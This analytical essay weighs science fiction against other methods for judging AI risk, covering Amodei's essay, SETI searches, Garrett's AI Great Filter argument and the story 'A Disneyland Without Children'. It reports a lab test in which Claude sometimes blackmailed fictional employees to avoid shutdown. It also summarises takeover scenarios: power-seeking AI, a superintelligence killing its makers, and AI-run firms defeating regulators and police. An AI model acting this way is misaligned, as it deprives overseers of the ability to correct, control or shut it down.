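# Science fiction as a method for exploring AI risk

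## The argument that only fiction can show how AI turns out

Science fiction supplies much of the vocabulary people use to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence, and some writers also treat it as a way to learn about them. AI risk is the harm that very capable AI systems could do, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against human wishes. The hardest questions about AI risk concern the long run, and there is no historical record to draw on because no society has yet lived through the arrival of machines more capable than its members. A novel or film can give a full account of how that arrival might go, but people disagree about whether such an account can teach anyone anything about real AI.

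Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, starts from this missing record in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on his website on 26 January 2026. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. An astronomer has detected the first radio signal from an alien civilisation, and an international panel considering her as humanity's envoy asks what single question she would put to the aliens. She would ask, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei thinks the question fits the present moment in AI exactly, and writes, "I wish we had the aliens' answer to guide us."

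The question is a line from *Contact*, which began in the early 1980s as a screenplay outline by the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ann Druyan (Dreier, 2022). Sagan turned it into a novel in 1985, and the film came out in 1997. At the end of his essay, Amodei returns to Sagan and imagines the same story on "thousands of worlds", where one species after another goes through industrialisation, develops nuclear weapons and, if it survives both, learns to build machines that think. We can't observe any such worlds, so we can't count how many species survive.

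Amodei doesn't conclude from this that we should turn to novels. Other people have come close to that conclusion, though the argument for it has no canonical text. The version below is a reconstruction from scattered statements:

1. How advanced AI turns out in the long run matters enormously, and we need some view of it before it happens.
2. We have one planet, and we cannot rerun its history.
3. We cannot observe any other civilisation that has built advanced AI.
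4. Fiction can play an outcome through, from the invention to whatever has come of it centuries later.
5. Therefore fiction is the only method we have for learning how AI turns out.

Amodei's essay contains both the stakes and the regret about the aliens. Searches for extraterrestrial civilisations have so far found none, with or without AI. The plainest statement of the claim about fiction is much older and more casual. It comes from a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, about whether fiction can give its readers insight, meaning ideas that help a limited thinker reason better without being observations of anything. One user thought it a sad day when the best or only source of relevant insight is fiction. Another asked whether we shouldn't expect fiction to be a primary source of insight, perhaps the only one, about things that do not exist yet.

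The reply was "Not in a sane world." The replier argued that serious analysis of the possible future should do this work, and that asking directly what could happen should be more useful than asking which "weakly plausible setting" would carry an entertaining story within the limits of a genre. To illustrate, the replier contrasted *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network turns on humanity, with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything within reach, including people, into more of them.

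The questioner conceded at once and kept only the historical point that most of them would never have encountered certain ideas about the future if they had needed to wait for serious studies.

That was probably too quick. The reply is right about what shapes a story, since a screenwriter picks events that will hold an audience and has no particular reason to pick likely ones. But the paperclip maximiser is also invented, and nobody who reasons about it has observed one. Unlike those of *The Terminator*, its details were not chosen to attract an audience. In *Fiction, Fact, and Science*, the philosopher Colin McGinn uses the example of Einstein's ride on a beam of light to make the general point that a thought experiment is an imaginary scenario designed to convey truths, and that no one complains that it is false.

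Since analysis also uses imagination, fiction needs a narrower definition. Here it means novels, films, short stories and narrative scenarios, which are accounts of one possible future written to inform people's judgement and not only to entertain them. All of these tell a sequence of invented events. A bare thought experiment, which sets up an imagined case to test a claim or see what it implies, doesn't count as fiction here, though adding a character and a sequence of events could turn it into a short story. Amodei also uses a thought experiment, asking the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would.

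### The strong claim and the weak claim

Even with the terms fixed, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If nobody can rerun history or watch another civilisation, then nobody can observe a finished case, but other evidence may still bear on the question. A doctor who has never seen a new disease run its course can learn something about it from early symptoms, related diseases, and tests on infected cells. To conclude that only fiction can show how AI turns out, one must also assume, wrongly, that the only options are observing finished cases and inventing them.

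Amodei's own essay is a counterexample. He wishes for the aliens' answer but continues without it, mostly using methods other than storytelling. He extrapolates from the steady growth of AI abilities as developers add computing power and training. He looks at past attackers, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, to ask who might misuse a powerful AI. He also reports laboratory experiments. In one, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the employees who controlled the shutdown button.

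The employees in that experiment were fictional, which makes it a useful case to compare with a novel. The researchers invented the situation, but they did not write the ending; they had to run the model to get it. A novelist writes both. Critics have objected that such experiments are artificial and more or less entrap the model, and Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps which developers will recognise only in hindsight. That dispute is about how far the result carries over to real use. It leaves alone the fact that the result could have come out differently whatever the researchers expected, and no event in a novel can do that to its author. (Some researchers now run experiments on whole simulated futures, which is a further alternative.)

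The claim that fiction is the only method for learning how AI turns out is stronger than the claim that it is one legitimate method among several. The stronger claim is false if any other method yields some information, and the experiments and trends in Amodei's essay do.

The strongest version of this claim concerns the very long run. Tests on Claude cover only present models, and trend lines are good for a few years at most, while a novel can describe a society two centuries after the machines arrive. But plain argument can reach just as far. Amodei describes an argument, which he dates back at least 20 years, that an AI that learns to pursue many different goals will find that power helps with nearly all of them, come to seek it everywhere, and eventually take it from humans. The argument needs no characters or scenes to reach the end of human control. Amodei doesn't accept it as proof.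 He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. He is talking about theory, but his warning applies at least as well to fiction. Analysts and novelists can both describe a future beyond the reach of data, but neither can check those descriptions.

The weak claim survives all this, and it seems to be all that most defenders of fiction want. L Rudolf L, a writer on LessWrong, observes that transformative AI (AI that would remake society) is hard to visualise, and that there are too few concrete stories and scenarios, with good futures even scarcer than disasters. Pointing out this shortage doesn't rule out other methods. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejects a similar argument that we should use science fiction authors' thinking because they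 have already tried to visualise the future.

### Four jobs of a story

Whether it is legitimate to use stories in discussions of AI depends on the purpose. People use them for at least four purposes, and a story that serves one can be useless for another.

The least fiction can do is suggest a possibility that the reader had not considered. Amodei lists strange ways an AI's reasoning could go wrong. For example, it might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat all the other players. In a footnote he points to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy fights real battles that he believes are simulated. The novel can suggest this possibility without being realistic about anything else. But suggesting possibilities may be too easy. Amodei remarks that he could produce dozens of scenarios about AI distorting human life if he sat down with the creator of *Black Mirror*,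 the television series about unpleasant near futures. Readers would need something besides more stories to decide which of those scenarios deserve their time.

Tracing consequences is more demanding. The author takes a premise as given and works out, step by step, what would follow from it. In the short story *A Disneyland Without Children*, two explorers study a planet through a telescope feed and see grey slabs hundreds of metres long, with streams of vehicles moving between them and crossing at the junctions through exactly timed gaps. They guess that they are looking at factories, "with no one home to turn the lights on". A reader can judge such work without believing the premise, by checking whether each step follows from the one before. The author can cheat on these steps, because the author chooses both the premise and everything that happens after it.

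Some readers think the events in a story are more likely after reading it. L Rudolf L calls a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo "near-prophetic", and anyone who therefore gives more credit to Kokotajlo's next scenario is using stories in this way. This is reasonable only if the story is evidence that the events will happen.

Evidence for a claim is an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. Suppose a man wonders whether it rained last night. It rains on one night in four, so he starts with odds of 1 to 3 that it did. He looks out and sees that the street is wet. The street is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because the council sometimes washes it, after 10% of dry nights. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 divided by 10, or 9. Multiplying his starting odds by 9 gives 9 to 3, or 3 to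 1, which is a 75% probability that it rained.

Now suppose that instead of looking outside, he reads a short story by his neighbour in which it rained that night. She wrote it a week ago, without knowing what the weather would be. She would have written the same story whether or not it was going to rain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his odds should stay at 1 to 3, however vividly she describes the rain.

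It would be different if the neighbour were a meteorologist who wrote the story last night with the charts in front of her. Say she puts rain into her stories on 60% of the nights when it is coming and on 20% of the others. The ratio is then 3, and the man's odds go to 1 to 1. But her knowledge of the charts did that, and she could have passed it on in a one-line forecast. Something similar holds for a scenario about AI: it can be evidence as the testimony of a well-informed author, and how much it is worth depends on how often that author and others like them have been right. One near-prophetic scenario means little until we know how many comparable scenarios missed. (A story may also move a reader's probabilities by bringing up something the reader had left out, but then it is suggesting a possibility, and the reader has to find the evidence elsewhere.)

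Fiction's remaining use is to persuade an audience. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, the pseudonymous skluug proposes answering yes when the public asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*: "Skynet from Terminator is what AI risk people are worried about." Apart from the time travel, skluug considers this the more honest answer about Skynet, the network in the films. Amodei thinks such talk does damage. He says some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and helped cause a backlash. He apparently doesn't object to every use of the genre, since he named his section on AI systems that escape control after a line the computer speaks to an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He and skluug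 disagree about how audiences react, so showing that a film is accurate or inaccurate wouldn't settle the question.

A story that persuades people to act can make its own prediction false. In *Sci fi warnings and optimism calling*, the novelist David Brin (2016) credits science fiction with "self-preventing prophecies", warnings that people heed in time to prevent what they describe. Afterwards, a successful warning would look like a forecast that was simply wrong, so the absence of a disaster does not prove that the warning worked. To show that it did, we would need evidence that people read the story and acted differently as a result.

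AI systems also learn from these stories, because developers train them on huge amounts of text that includes many tales of machines that rebel. Amodei worries that these tales could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so make rebellion more likely. Anthropic tries to use the same effect for good by training Claude on a written constitution that describes what a good AI would be like. Amodei compares this to a child imitating the virtues of characters in books.

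## What the search for other civilisations has shown about AI

The argument that only fiction can show how AI turns out assumes that we cannot observe another civilisation that has built advanced AI. Astronomers have been looking for other civilisations since 1960, when Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby Sun-like stars and found no artificial signal from either. Researchers in the field he began, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), soon took an interest in AI. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, the historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau (2024) quotes the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who warned in 1965 that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization" and that one of them might be fatal. His example was "a crisis precipitated by the creation of artificial intelligent beings". In 1971, at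 the first US–Soviet conference on the search, the scientists spent an afternoon discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy the world.

The physicist Philip Morrison, who was at the conference, had supervised the construction of the Nagasaki bomb, seen its effects as a member of the survey team, and become a campaigner against nuclear weapons. He proposed calling SETI the "archaeology of the future". Archaeologists learn about our past from what earlier societies left behind, and Morrison thought SETI could show us what we might become. For AI, this could give us real cases and greatly reduce the need for invented ones, but only if astronomers found a society that had built advanced AI and could tell from the evidence how that had turned out.

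### What a telescope could detect

A technosignature is a sign of technology that someone could detect from another star system. Most searches have looked for radio signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, because nature doesn't seem to make them. Czech, MacMahon and colleagues (2026) report in *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* that one of the narrowest natural radio features known is about 550 hertz wide. Their system can pick out signals about 1 hertz wide. The frequency of a signal from a distant planet should also drift as that planet and ours move, which helps astronomers tell it from a nearby transmitter on the ground.

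A civilisation's waste heat could reveal it even if it sent no signals. If it surrounded its star with structures to collect the starlight (a Dyson sphere), those structures would warm up and glow in the infrared. Charbonneau also mentions a NASA-funded project to catalogue gases, such as chlorofluorocarbons, that could reveal industry if found in a distant planet's atmosphere. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures* that some signs of technology could last for geological ages after their makers had died out. A telescope might therefore, in principle, find traces of a civilisation that AI had already destroyed.

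It's much harder to see how anyone would know that AI had done it. Suppose astronomers found an old star with too much infrared light and managed to rule out dust. They could estimate how much starlight the structures were catching and how warm they were. They could not tell whether the builders were living creatures, machines working for living creatures, or machines that had replaced them. If the system gave off no radio signals, they could not tell whether the builders had died before the machines took over, died because of it, or simply stopped using radio. The light shows the system at one date, and motives, causes and the order of events are not in it. (The explorers in *A Disneyland Without Children* have much the same trouble with a whole planet of factories in view.)

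A message from another civilisation might contain the answer that Amodei wishes he had from the aliens in *Contact*. Drake wrote in 1992 that he fully expected an alien civilisation to leave us "vast libraries of useful information". We would have only the senders' word for what they told us, though, and we would hear only from civilisations that had lasted long enough to send a message.

### What the searches have found

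Nobody has found a message or any other confirmed technosignature. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes one of the larger radio searches, which covered more than 70,000 stars from the University of California, Los Angeles. Software traced 99.5% of the 100 million candidate signals to human technology, and people checked the rest by eye and found that they were also from human technology. Margot calculates, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in about 16,000 stars within 20,000 light-years has a transmitter his search could detect. Such a transmitter would have to look at least as bright as one radiating 5 × 10¹⁶ watts in every direction.

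A search for narrow signals would miss a civilisation that spreads its transmissions over many frequencies, as we increasingly do. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) therefore looked for excess radio emission across a broad band from stars within about 326 light-years, using sky-survey images from 2017 to 2026. In the first set of images, he found 51 stars whose positions matched a radio source, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the last source turned out not to be at its star. He then measured nearly every star in every available set of images. Among the stars where he could have recognised a transmitter, he found one steady detection (1.3 expected by chance) and three stars that showed up at least once (1.9 expected).

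Croft's typical detection limit for a single star is 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz. He quotes an estimate that Earth's combined radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, so a copy of Earth around one of those stars would be roughly a million times too faint for him to detect.

Astronomers have also found some promising candidates. Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year, $100 million programme that began in 2015, found a narrow signal in observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. According to *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026), it was the first signal to pass every filter the programme then had. The team reanalysed the data, found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that this one also came from human technology.

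The search for waste heat has had similar results. One project searched about five million stars and found a handful with unexplained infrared light, all small red dwarfs. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. In each case, the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy almost exactly behind the star, which an older telescope had blurred together with it.

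Other recent results are also negative. Mogensen (2026), in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*, reports no signal from a comet that came from outside the Solar System. A search of K2-18b, a planet 124 light-years away that may have an ocean, found no likely artificial narrowband signals comparable in strength to those our own technology produces. But Tomaswick (2026), in *Are There Aliens on the Famous Exoplanet K2-18b?*, notes that the team discarded everything below a certain strength to remove false alarms, and may have discarded weak real signals too.

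So the premise needs rewording. We could observe another civilisation if it were bright enough and near enough, and so far we haven't.

### The Great Filter and Garrett's argument

Some people think the silence is informative. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about a million years, and Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so Vidal and colleagues calculate that there has been time for 4,500 crossings. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from similar reasoning that we are alone, since otherwise somebody would have arrived. Vidal and colleagues call that argument flawed because we have barely looked for most of the traces that visitors might leave.

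Another explanation is the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's term for a step between lifeless matter and a civilisation spread across the stars that almost nothing gets past. If that step is behind us (the origin of life, say), we have been very lucky. If it is ahead of us, we probably won't get past it. A technology could be the filter if nearly every advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery nearly always leads to disaster, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes.

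In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the Manchester astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes AI as the filter. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in our galaxy and develop AI, and later superintelligence, as a natural stage in their history. He describes two main ways this could end badly. Rival groups may hand their weapons over to AI, and a conflict that moves faster than anyone intended could become a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligence may come to see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus.

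Garrett thinks a species living on several planets might survive, because the others could learn from a disaster on one. But superintelligence could be a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement off Earth may take many decades or centuries. If other civilisations develop the two technologies in the same order, nearly all of them collapse while they still live on only one planet. He estimates that such a civilisation can communicate by radio for 100 to 200 years, a period called L.

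He then turns to the Drake equation, which Drake presented in 1961 to organise discussion of how many civilisations there might be. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of factors (how many stars have planets, how many of those planets suit life, how often life, intelligence and technology follow) and then by L. The astronomical factors together come to about 0.1. For the others Garrett uses another 0.1, which he admits is optimistic. So the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy, N, is

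N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L,

and a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two.

The result depends mostly on L, an input that Garrett estimates by judging how a race between AI and space settlement will turn out on Earth, where it is still unfinished. In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (2024), a popular account of the paper, he gives a lower figure of less than 100 years. He counts the 80 years from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence. The paper's range seems to run until the collapse itself, which must come before a civilisation settles other planets but may come later than superintelligence. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, giving "less than 200 years" in the abstract and "a few hundred years" in the conclusions. The choice of figure makes little difference, since 80 years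 would make N about 0.8.

The failure of SETI surveys to find anything is consistent with a short lifetime for civilisations, as Garrett says, but also with a very long one. Margot's later limit of one star in 16,000, applied roughly to a galaxy of 100 billion stars, allows for about six million powerful transmitters. If each civilisation had one, Garrett's formula would allow the lifetime, L, to be as long as 600 million years. And if the biologists who put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower are right, the galaxy could be silent because almost no civilisations arise in it, even if AI destroys none of them.

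Garrett has more difficulty explaining what happens to the machines. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a largely sympathetic discussion on a website about interstellar exploration, raises the point that a machine culture that replaced its makers should itself be visible. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. He takes their absence as a further sign of a filter, so his filter has to stop the machines as well as their makers. A nuclear war might stop both, but the engineered virus would kill only the makers and leave a working superintelligence behind.

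Other civilisations may have built machines that we can't detect. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes AI that spreads far faster than its makers could, ignores other life, and communicates so efficiently that no signals reach us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), partly a reply to Garrett, likewise predicts that a civilisation that gets through the dangerous period will send out at least some quiet probes. Either paper could be right, and if so, the silence no longer suggests that anything stopped the machines.

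One reader of Centauri Dreams complained that Garrett assumes his conclusion and fits the evidence to it. The complaint has some merit, because his argument requires almost every civilisation to develop AI, and to do so before it settles space. His only example is humanity, which has not yet built a superintelligence or a space settlement. Another reader doubted that other planets would be a refuge, since a superintelligence could reach them before the settlers did.

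### How much the silence is worth

People have drawn different conclusions about AI from our failure to detect other civilisations. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the silence may confirm that alien AI is dangerous, since civilisations that feared each other would hide.

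A likelihood calculation can show how far silence favours one explanation over another. The example below uses assumed numbers, not measurements. It assigns equal initial probabilities to three hypotheses about what usually happens to civilisations that build advanced AI. The second number in each row is the probability that the searches so far would have found nothing if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two numbers in each row, then dividing each product by the sum of all three, gives the updated probabilities.

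| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends its makers and stays invisible | 1/3 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| AI ends its makers and expands visibly | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Makers survive without visible expansion | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Silence lowers the probability of visible expansion from 0.33 to 0.13. It barely helps distinguish invisible AI that killed its makers from makers who are alive and keeping to themselves, which is the comparison people worried about AI would most like to settle. The likelihood ratio between those two is 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04.

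More searching of the same kind would do little to separate the two quiet hypotheses. If astronomers searched so thoroughly that visible expansion had only a 1% chance of being missed, and still saw nothing, the two hypotheses would have probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49. To separate them, a telescope would have to be sensitive enough to detect the ordinary radio leakage of a living civilisation. For a planet like ours, Croft's search was about a million times less sensitive than that.

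The table also has an odd consequence for Garrett's argument. AI ends its makers in two of the three rows, so that outcome starts with a probability of 0.67, which falls to 0.58 once the silence is taken into account. The silence is therefore mildly reassuring on these numbers, but only because the table leaves out makers who survive and expand visibly. If they are included with an equal share and the same 0.30 chance of silence, the probability that AI ends its makers barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.51. Observer selection weakens the evidence further. If visibly expanding machines had reached Earth long ago, humans might never have evolved, so anyone who is here to look is more likely to see an empty sky.

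### Earthly fears in the sky

SETI scientists have said a lot about AI, even though the silence is little evidence about it. Charbonneau's explanation is that they "project our anxieties about our own civilization onto extraterrestrials". Her best examples come from the Cold War. At the 1971 conference, the astronomer James Elliot proposed exploding the combined American and Soviet nuclear arsenals far from Earth, which would get rid of the weapons and produce X-rays that other civilisations could detect. Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet thermonuclear bomb, suggested setting off a series of nuclear explosions around the Solar System as signals. In 2022, when people were worried about the climate, a SETI symposium included talks on how to detect alien pollution. Dougan's paper, published after Charbonneau's article, also fits the pattern, since it mainly proposes that falling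 birth rates are the Great Filter.

Charbonneau thinks it would be wrong to dismiss SETI for this, and says that its attention to current worries helps it find new strategies. The origin of an idea also doesn't make it false. Shklovsky may have been thinking about Earth when he warned of artificial beings, and still have been right about other planets. The difficulty comes when somebody uses such an idea as evidence about Earth. Garrett takes a fear about AI on Earth, supposes that it comes true across the galaxy, and then uses that supposed outcome to argue that we should regulate AI quickly. Regulation may well be a good idea, but the only evidence from beyond Earth in his argument is that we have detected no other civilisations.

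This makes part of SETI resemble fiction. Drake named his first search Project Ozma, after a princess in L. Frank Baum's Oz novels, whose narrator keeps in touch with Oz by radio. Naudé borrows more than a name. He says the hypotheses behind his thought experiment are "based not on science fiction", but one of his two main arguments comes from Cixin Liu's *The Dark Forest*, in which every civilisation hides because any other might destroy it. Naudé sets this out as a game in which Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and an alien civilisation that hears a broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. Since a strike would destroy us, silence is the better choice. This conclusion follows from the payoffs, but they are as invented as the novel, and Naudé's careful reasoning from them gives no reason to think the premise is true.

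Imagination also affects what astronomers look for. Searching for narrow radio signals made sense when most of Earth's radio leakage came from powerful broadcasting stations. As Croft explains, our transmitters have since become weaker, far more numerous and more spread out in frequency, so a search for a civilisation like the Earth of 1960 could miss one like the Earth of today.

SETI scientists imagined the possibilities they tested, but they could not choose what they observed. Zackrisson and colleagues could have found infrared light coming from the stars themselves, but they found two galaxies. The Breakthrough Listen team would surely have preferred an explanation other than radio interference for the signal from Proxima Centauri. Similarly, in the experiment where Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees, people imagined the possibility but could not choose the result. But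 the SETI results are about stars, galaxies and radio interference, and almost everything SETI scientists have said about AI comes from what they imagined.

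## A Disneyland Without Children: a story set on another planet

In *A Disneyland Without Children*, a short story that L Rudolf L posted on LessWrong in 2023, two explorers send probes down to a planet that holds the machines of a dead civilisation. They learn who built the machines and what happened to the builders. Telescopes might find such machines, but they could not show either of those things. If fiction can teach anyone about AI, this story should, because its author thought about the economics of the disaster and defended them when readers objected.

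### What the explorers find

Alice and Charlie have crossed interstellar space because of the Blight, a region 30 light-years across in which stars are dimming and their remaining light is shifting towards the infrared. The Blight is spreading at a third of the speed of light from a planet that used to show signs of intelligent life. They hope to find help, or at least a weapon, on the only other planet where astronomers had seen hints of a civilisation.

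They find factories covering most of the land, with no artificial lights and no radio transmissions. A few satellites remain, all at geostationary altitude and probably dead. Charlie later works out that satellites in lower orbits eventually fall, while those at that height stay up almost indefinitely. The explorers send rovers into the buildings. In one, robot arms sew black bead eyes onto purple plush toys, which drop off a conveyor belt into a vehicle. Over five days, Alice and Charlie catalogue what the planet makes, including phones, jewellery, supersonic aircraft, clothes that travel between warehouses until machines recycle them, and electric cars that nobody drives.

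They also tap a data cable, which carries unencrypted text in a language they can't read. Then a rover finds a skeleton in a cave beside a cabinet of disks, with instructions for reading them and enough labelled pictures to start a dictionary. This lets them translate a message from the cable, a polite note about order forms for new furniture with an offer of help from customer support.

The last file on the disks is a video history of the planet's inhabitants. It shows Newton's *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, Lincoln's words about government of the people, and an astronaut beside a flag on a barren surface. So the planet is Earth, and Alice and Charlie, despite their human names, are the aliens.

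A reader can check parts of the story by calculation. L Rudolf L has the Blight advance forty billion kilometres in five days, which is about right for a third of the speed of light (43 billion). The satellites' positions are also correct. But calculation can't settle whether automated companies would let people starve, which is the claim that matters for AI.

### How the planet emptied

The second half of the video consists of headlines. AI takes over routine writing and then office work. A web design agency becomes the first fully automated company. One chief executive resigns because the board expects deference to AI in every decision, and another company replaces its entire management to keep up with competitors. Automated companies earn 2.5 times the usual return on investment, and countries with advanced AI grow by 21% in a year.

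People notice that something is wrong and try to stop it. Crowds protest after learning that a company's AI board runs the think tank that has practically written national economic policy for two years. A government orders a raid on a company, but the police force is largely automated and doesn't comply. Campaigners try to ban AIs that maximise profit, but the big companies defeat the new regulations in court. Agricultural companies move into industries that make better use of the land, and reports of starvation follow. A revolution overthrows one government without interrupting business. When crowds swarm the railway lines, the trains run them over, because three weeks earlier an AI chief executive had ordered stronger trains and track to protect supplies.

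At the end of the video, a starving survivor who can find no food says from the cave, "On paper, I am rich beyond all imagination."

No machine in the story sets out to kill anyone, and most of the decisions make sense to whoever makes them. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to companies that don't, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Each has its own good reason to continue, and nobody can make them all stop.

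The machines also keep pursuing measures of success after those measures stop being useful. A measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. In early 2020, for example, airlines flew nearly empty planes around Europe because they would lose airport slots that they didn't use often enough. The rule was meant to reward airlines for carrying passengers, but they could satisfy it while carrying very few. In the story, profit tracks what people want as long as companies have to earn it from people. Once companies can earn it from one another, profit keeps rising while the people die.

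L Rudolf L took the story's outline mostly from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who worries that machines will become very good at pursuing what we can measure and neglect what we care about. Its title comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a society with extraordinary technology and wealth in which no being is conscious or has any welfare that matters morally, and calls it "A Disneyland without children."

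Bostrom's condition requires more than the death of every human being, because if the AIs running the factories could enjoy their work or suffer from it, the planet would still have inhabitants of a kind. One headline quotes an expert report that found "no sign of human-like consciousness" in the most advanced systems. The systems could still be conscious in a way unlike humans, and Alice and Charlie cannot test for that.

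In a later review of the story, L Rudolf L explains why it is fiction. Many people who worry about AI expect a slow catastrophe like Christiano's, but the few realistic stories about AI disasters mostly describe a sudden takeover, which is more cinematic. A description of many actors following local incentives towards a collective loss of control bores readers, but L Rudolf L thought that a rich and perfectly working world with nobody left in it might not. L Rudolf L also thinks it is very hard to make people understand a future and care about it without some evocative description. One reader reports using the story with left-leaning acquaintances who resist the idea that AI could be powerful, and says it works imperfectly but better than most alternatives. This is only one person's impression, but it concerns what the author most wanted the story to do.

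### What readers objected to

One commenter found the scenario far-fetched. They asked who was buying all these products and, if the customers were other AIs, why they would buy things they couldn't use.

L Rudolf L answered that an AI can buy for the same reason that a company's purchasing department does. An AI trained to make furniture sells to an AI trained to run a furniture shop, which sells to an AI trained to keep offices stocked. None of them needs to enjoy the furniture, but the economy needs closed loops, in which the money each AI spends eventually comes back to it through sales to others. As human customers disappear, AIs that aim to stay in business have a reason to look for such loops, and those that don't find one drop out. L Rudolf L admits that it isn't obvious who pays for the plush toys. An AI company might earn its money elsewhere and spend it on toys because of an old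 slogan from its training.

This seems to answer the objection as the commenter put it. Demand has to come from somebody with money and a goal, but nothing in economics requires that somebody to be human or to feel anything. It doesn't show that the loops would form, however. L Rudolf L chose the story's loops for simplicity, variety and narrative value, not by working out which were economically likely.

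The commenter also asked what had happened to services, the largest part of a developed economy, since a haircut or a hotel room needs a person to receive it. L Rudolf L replied that much of the service economy would have moved to computer networks, where AIs would sell software to other AIs, and that restaurants and hotels might have disappeared. In that case, most messages on a data cable should be about software, but the one that Alice and Charlie translate is about furniture, which L Rudolf L conceded was probably a mistake.

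Finally, the commenter asked why shareholders hadn't sold their shares once they saw where things were heading. L Rudolf L pointed out that every sale needs a buyer, and that if the companies were profitable, some hedge fund would buy the shares. There would also be no clear moment to sell, since the early years bring rapid growth and the danger appears only when AI control is nearly complete. And if most people and countries did refuse, the few that accepted would grow faster and eventually become dominant.

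The commenter also argued that language models already understand what people mean by shareholder value and so wouldn't pursue it to absurdity. L Rudolf L replied that using the words correctly is weak evidence about what a system will do. The furniture message illustrates this, because it is courteous and sensible even though it comes from a planet where everyone is dead.

L Rudolf L agreed that the exact scenario is unlikely, then listed the assumptions it depends on. The first column below gives those assumptions, and the second describes how the plot would change without them, based partly on his account and partly on inference from it.

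| Assumption | If it were false |
|---|---|
| The AIs can run an economy but are not vastly superhuman | Technology would keep advancing, and the planet would look much stranger |
| Their preferences are not very coherent, and none extend beyond Earth | They would spread to other stars, as the Blight does |
| No single AI is in charge | One planner could run everything, with no need for companies to trade |
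| They pursue their measures just far enough to cause extinction | People would survive, or nothing recognisable would be left |

The last assumption is the most delicate because it requires AIs that neglect human needs enough to starve everyone, yet still follow human habits closely enough to go on making sofas and toys. L Rudolf L says it isn't clear that any of these assumptions is true.

None of this made the story more probable, but it did give people claims to examine. A reader who dislikes the story can't test a detail like a plush toy, but can ask whether AI companies could sustain themselves by trading with one another, or whether shareholders could coordinate in time, and might even look for data.

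### Gradual disempowerment

Others were asking similar questions outside fiction. L Rudolf L learned only later that the blogger Scott Alexander had discussed an economy without people in 2016, and that the AI researcher Andrew Critch had written about one too. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the fullest treatment. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves steadily and never plots to take over.

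Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer governments and companies directly, by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and taxes. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff, so neither can stray too far from what those people will accept. If AI does the work, people lose this second kind of influence, which also weakens the first. Companies then have less reason to serve people, states that draw their revenue from AI have less reason to listen to citizens, and each failure makes the others harder to correct. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually be unable even to feed themselves.

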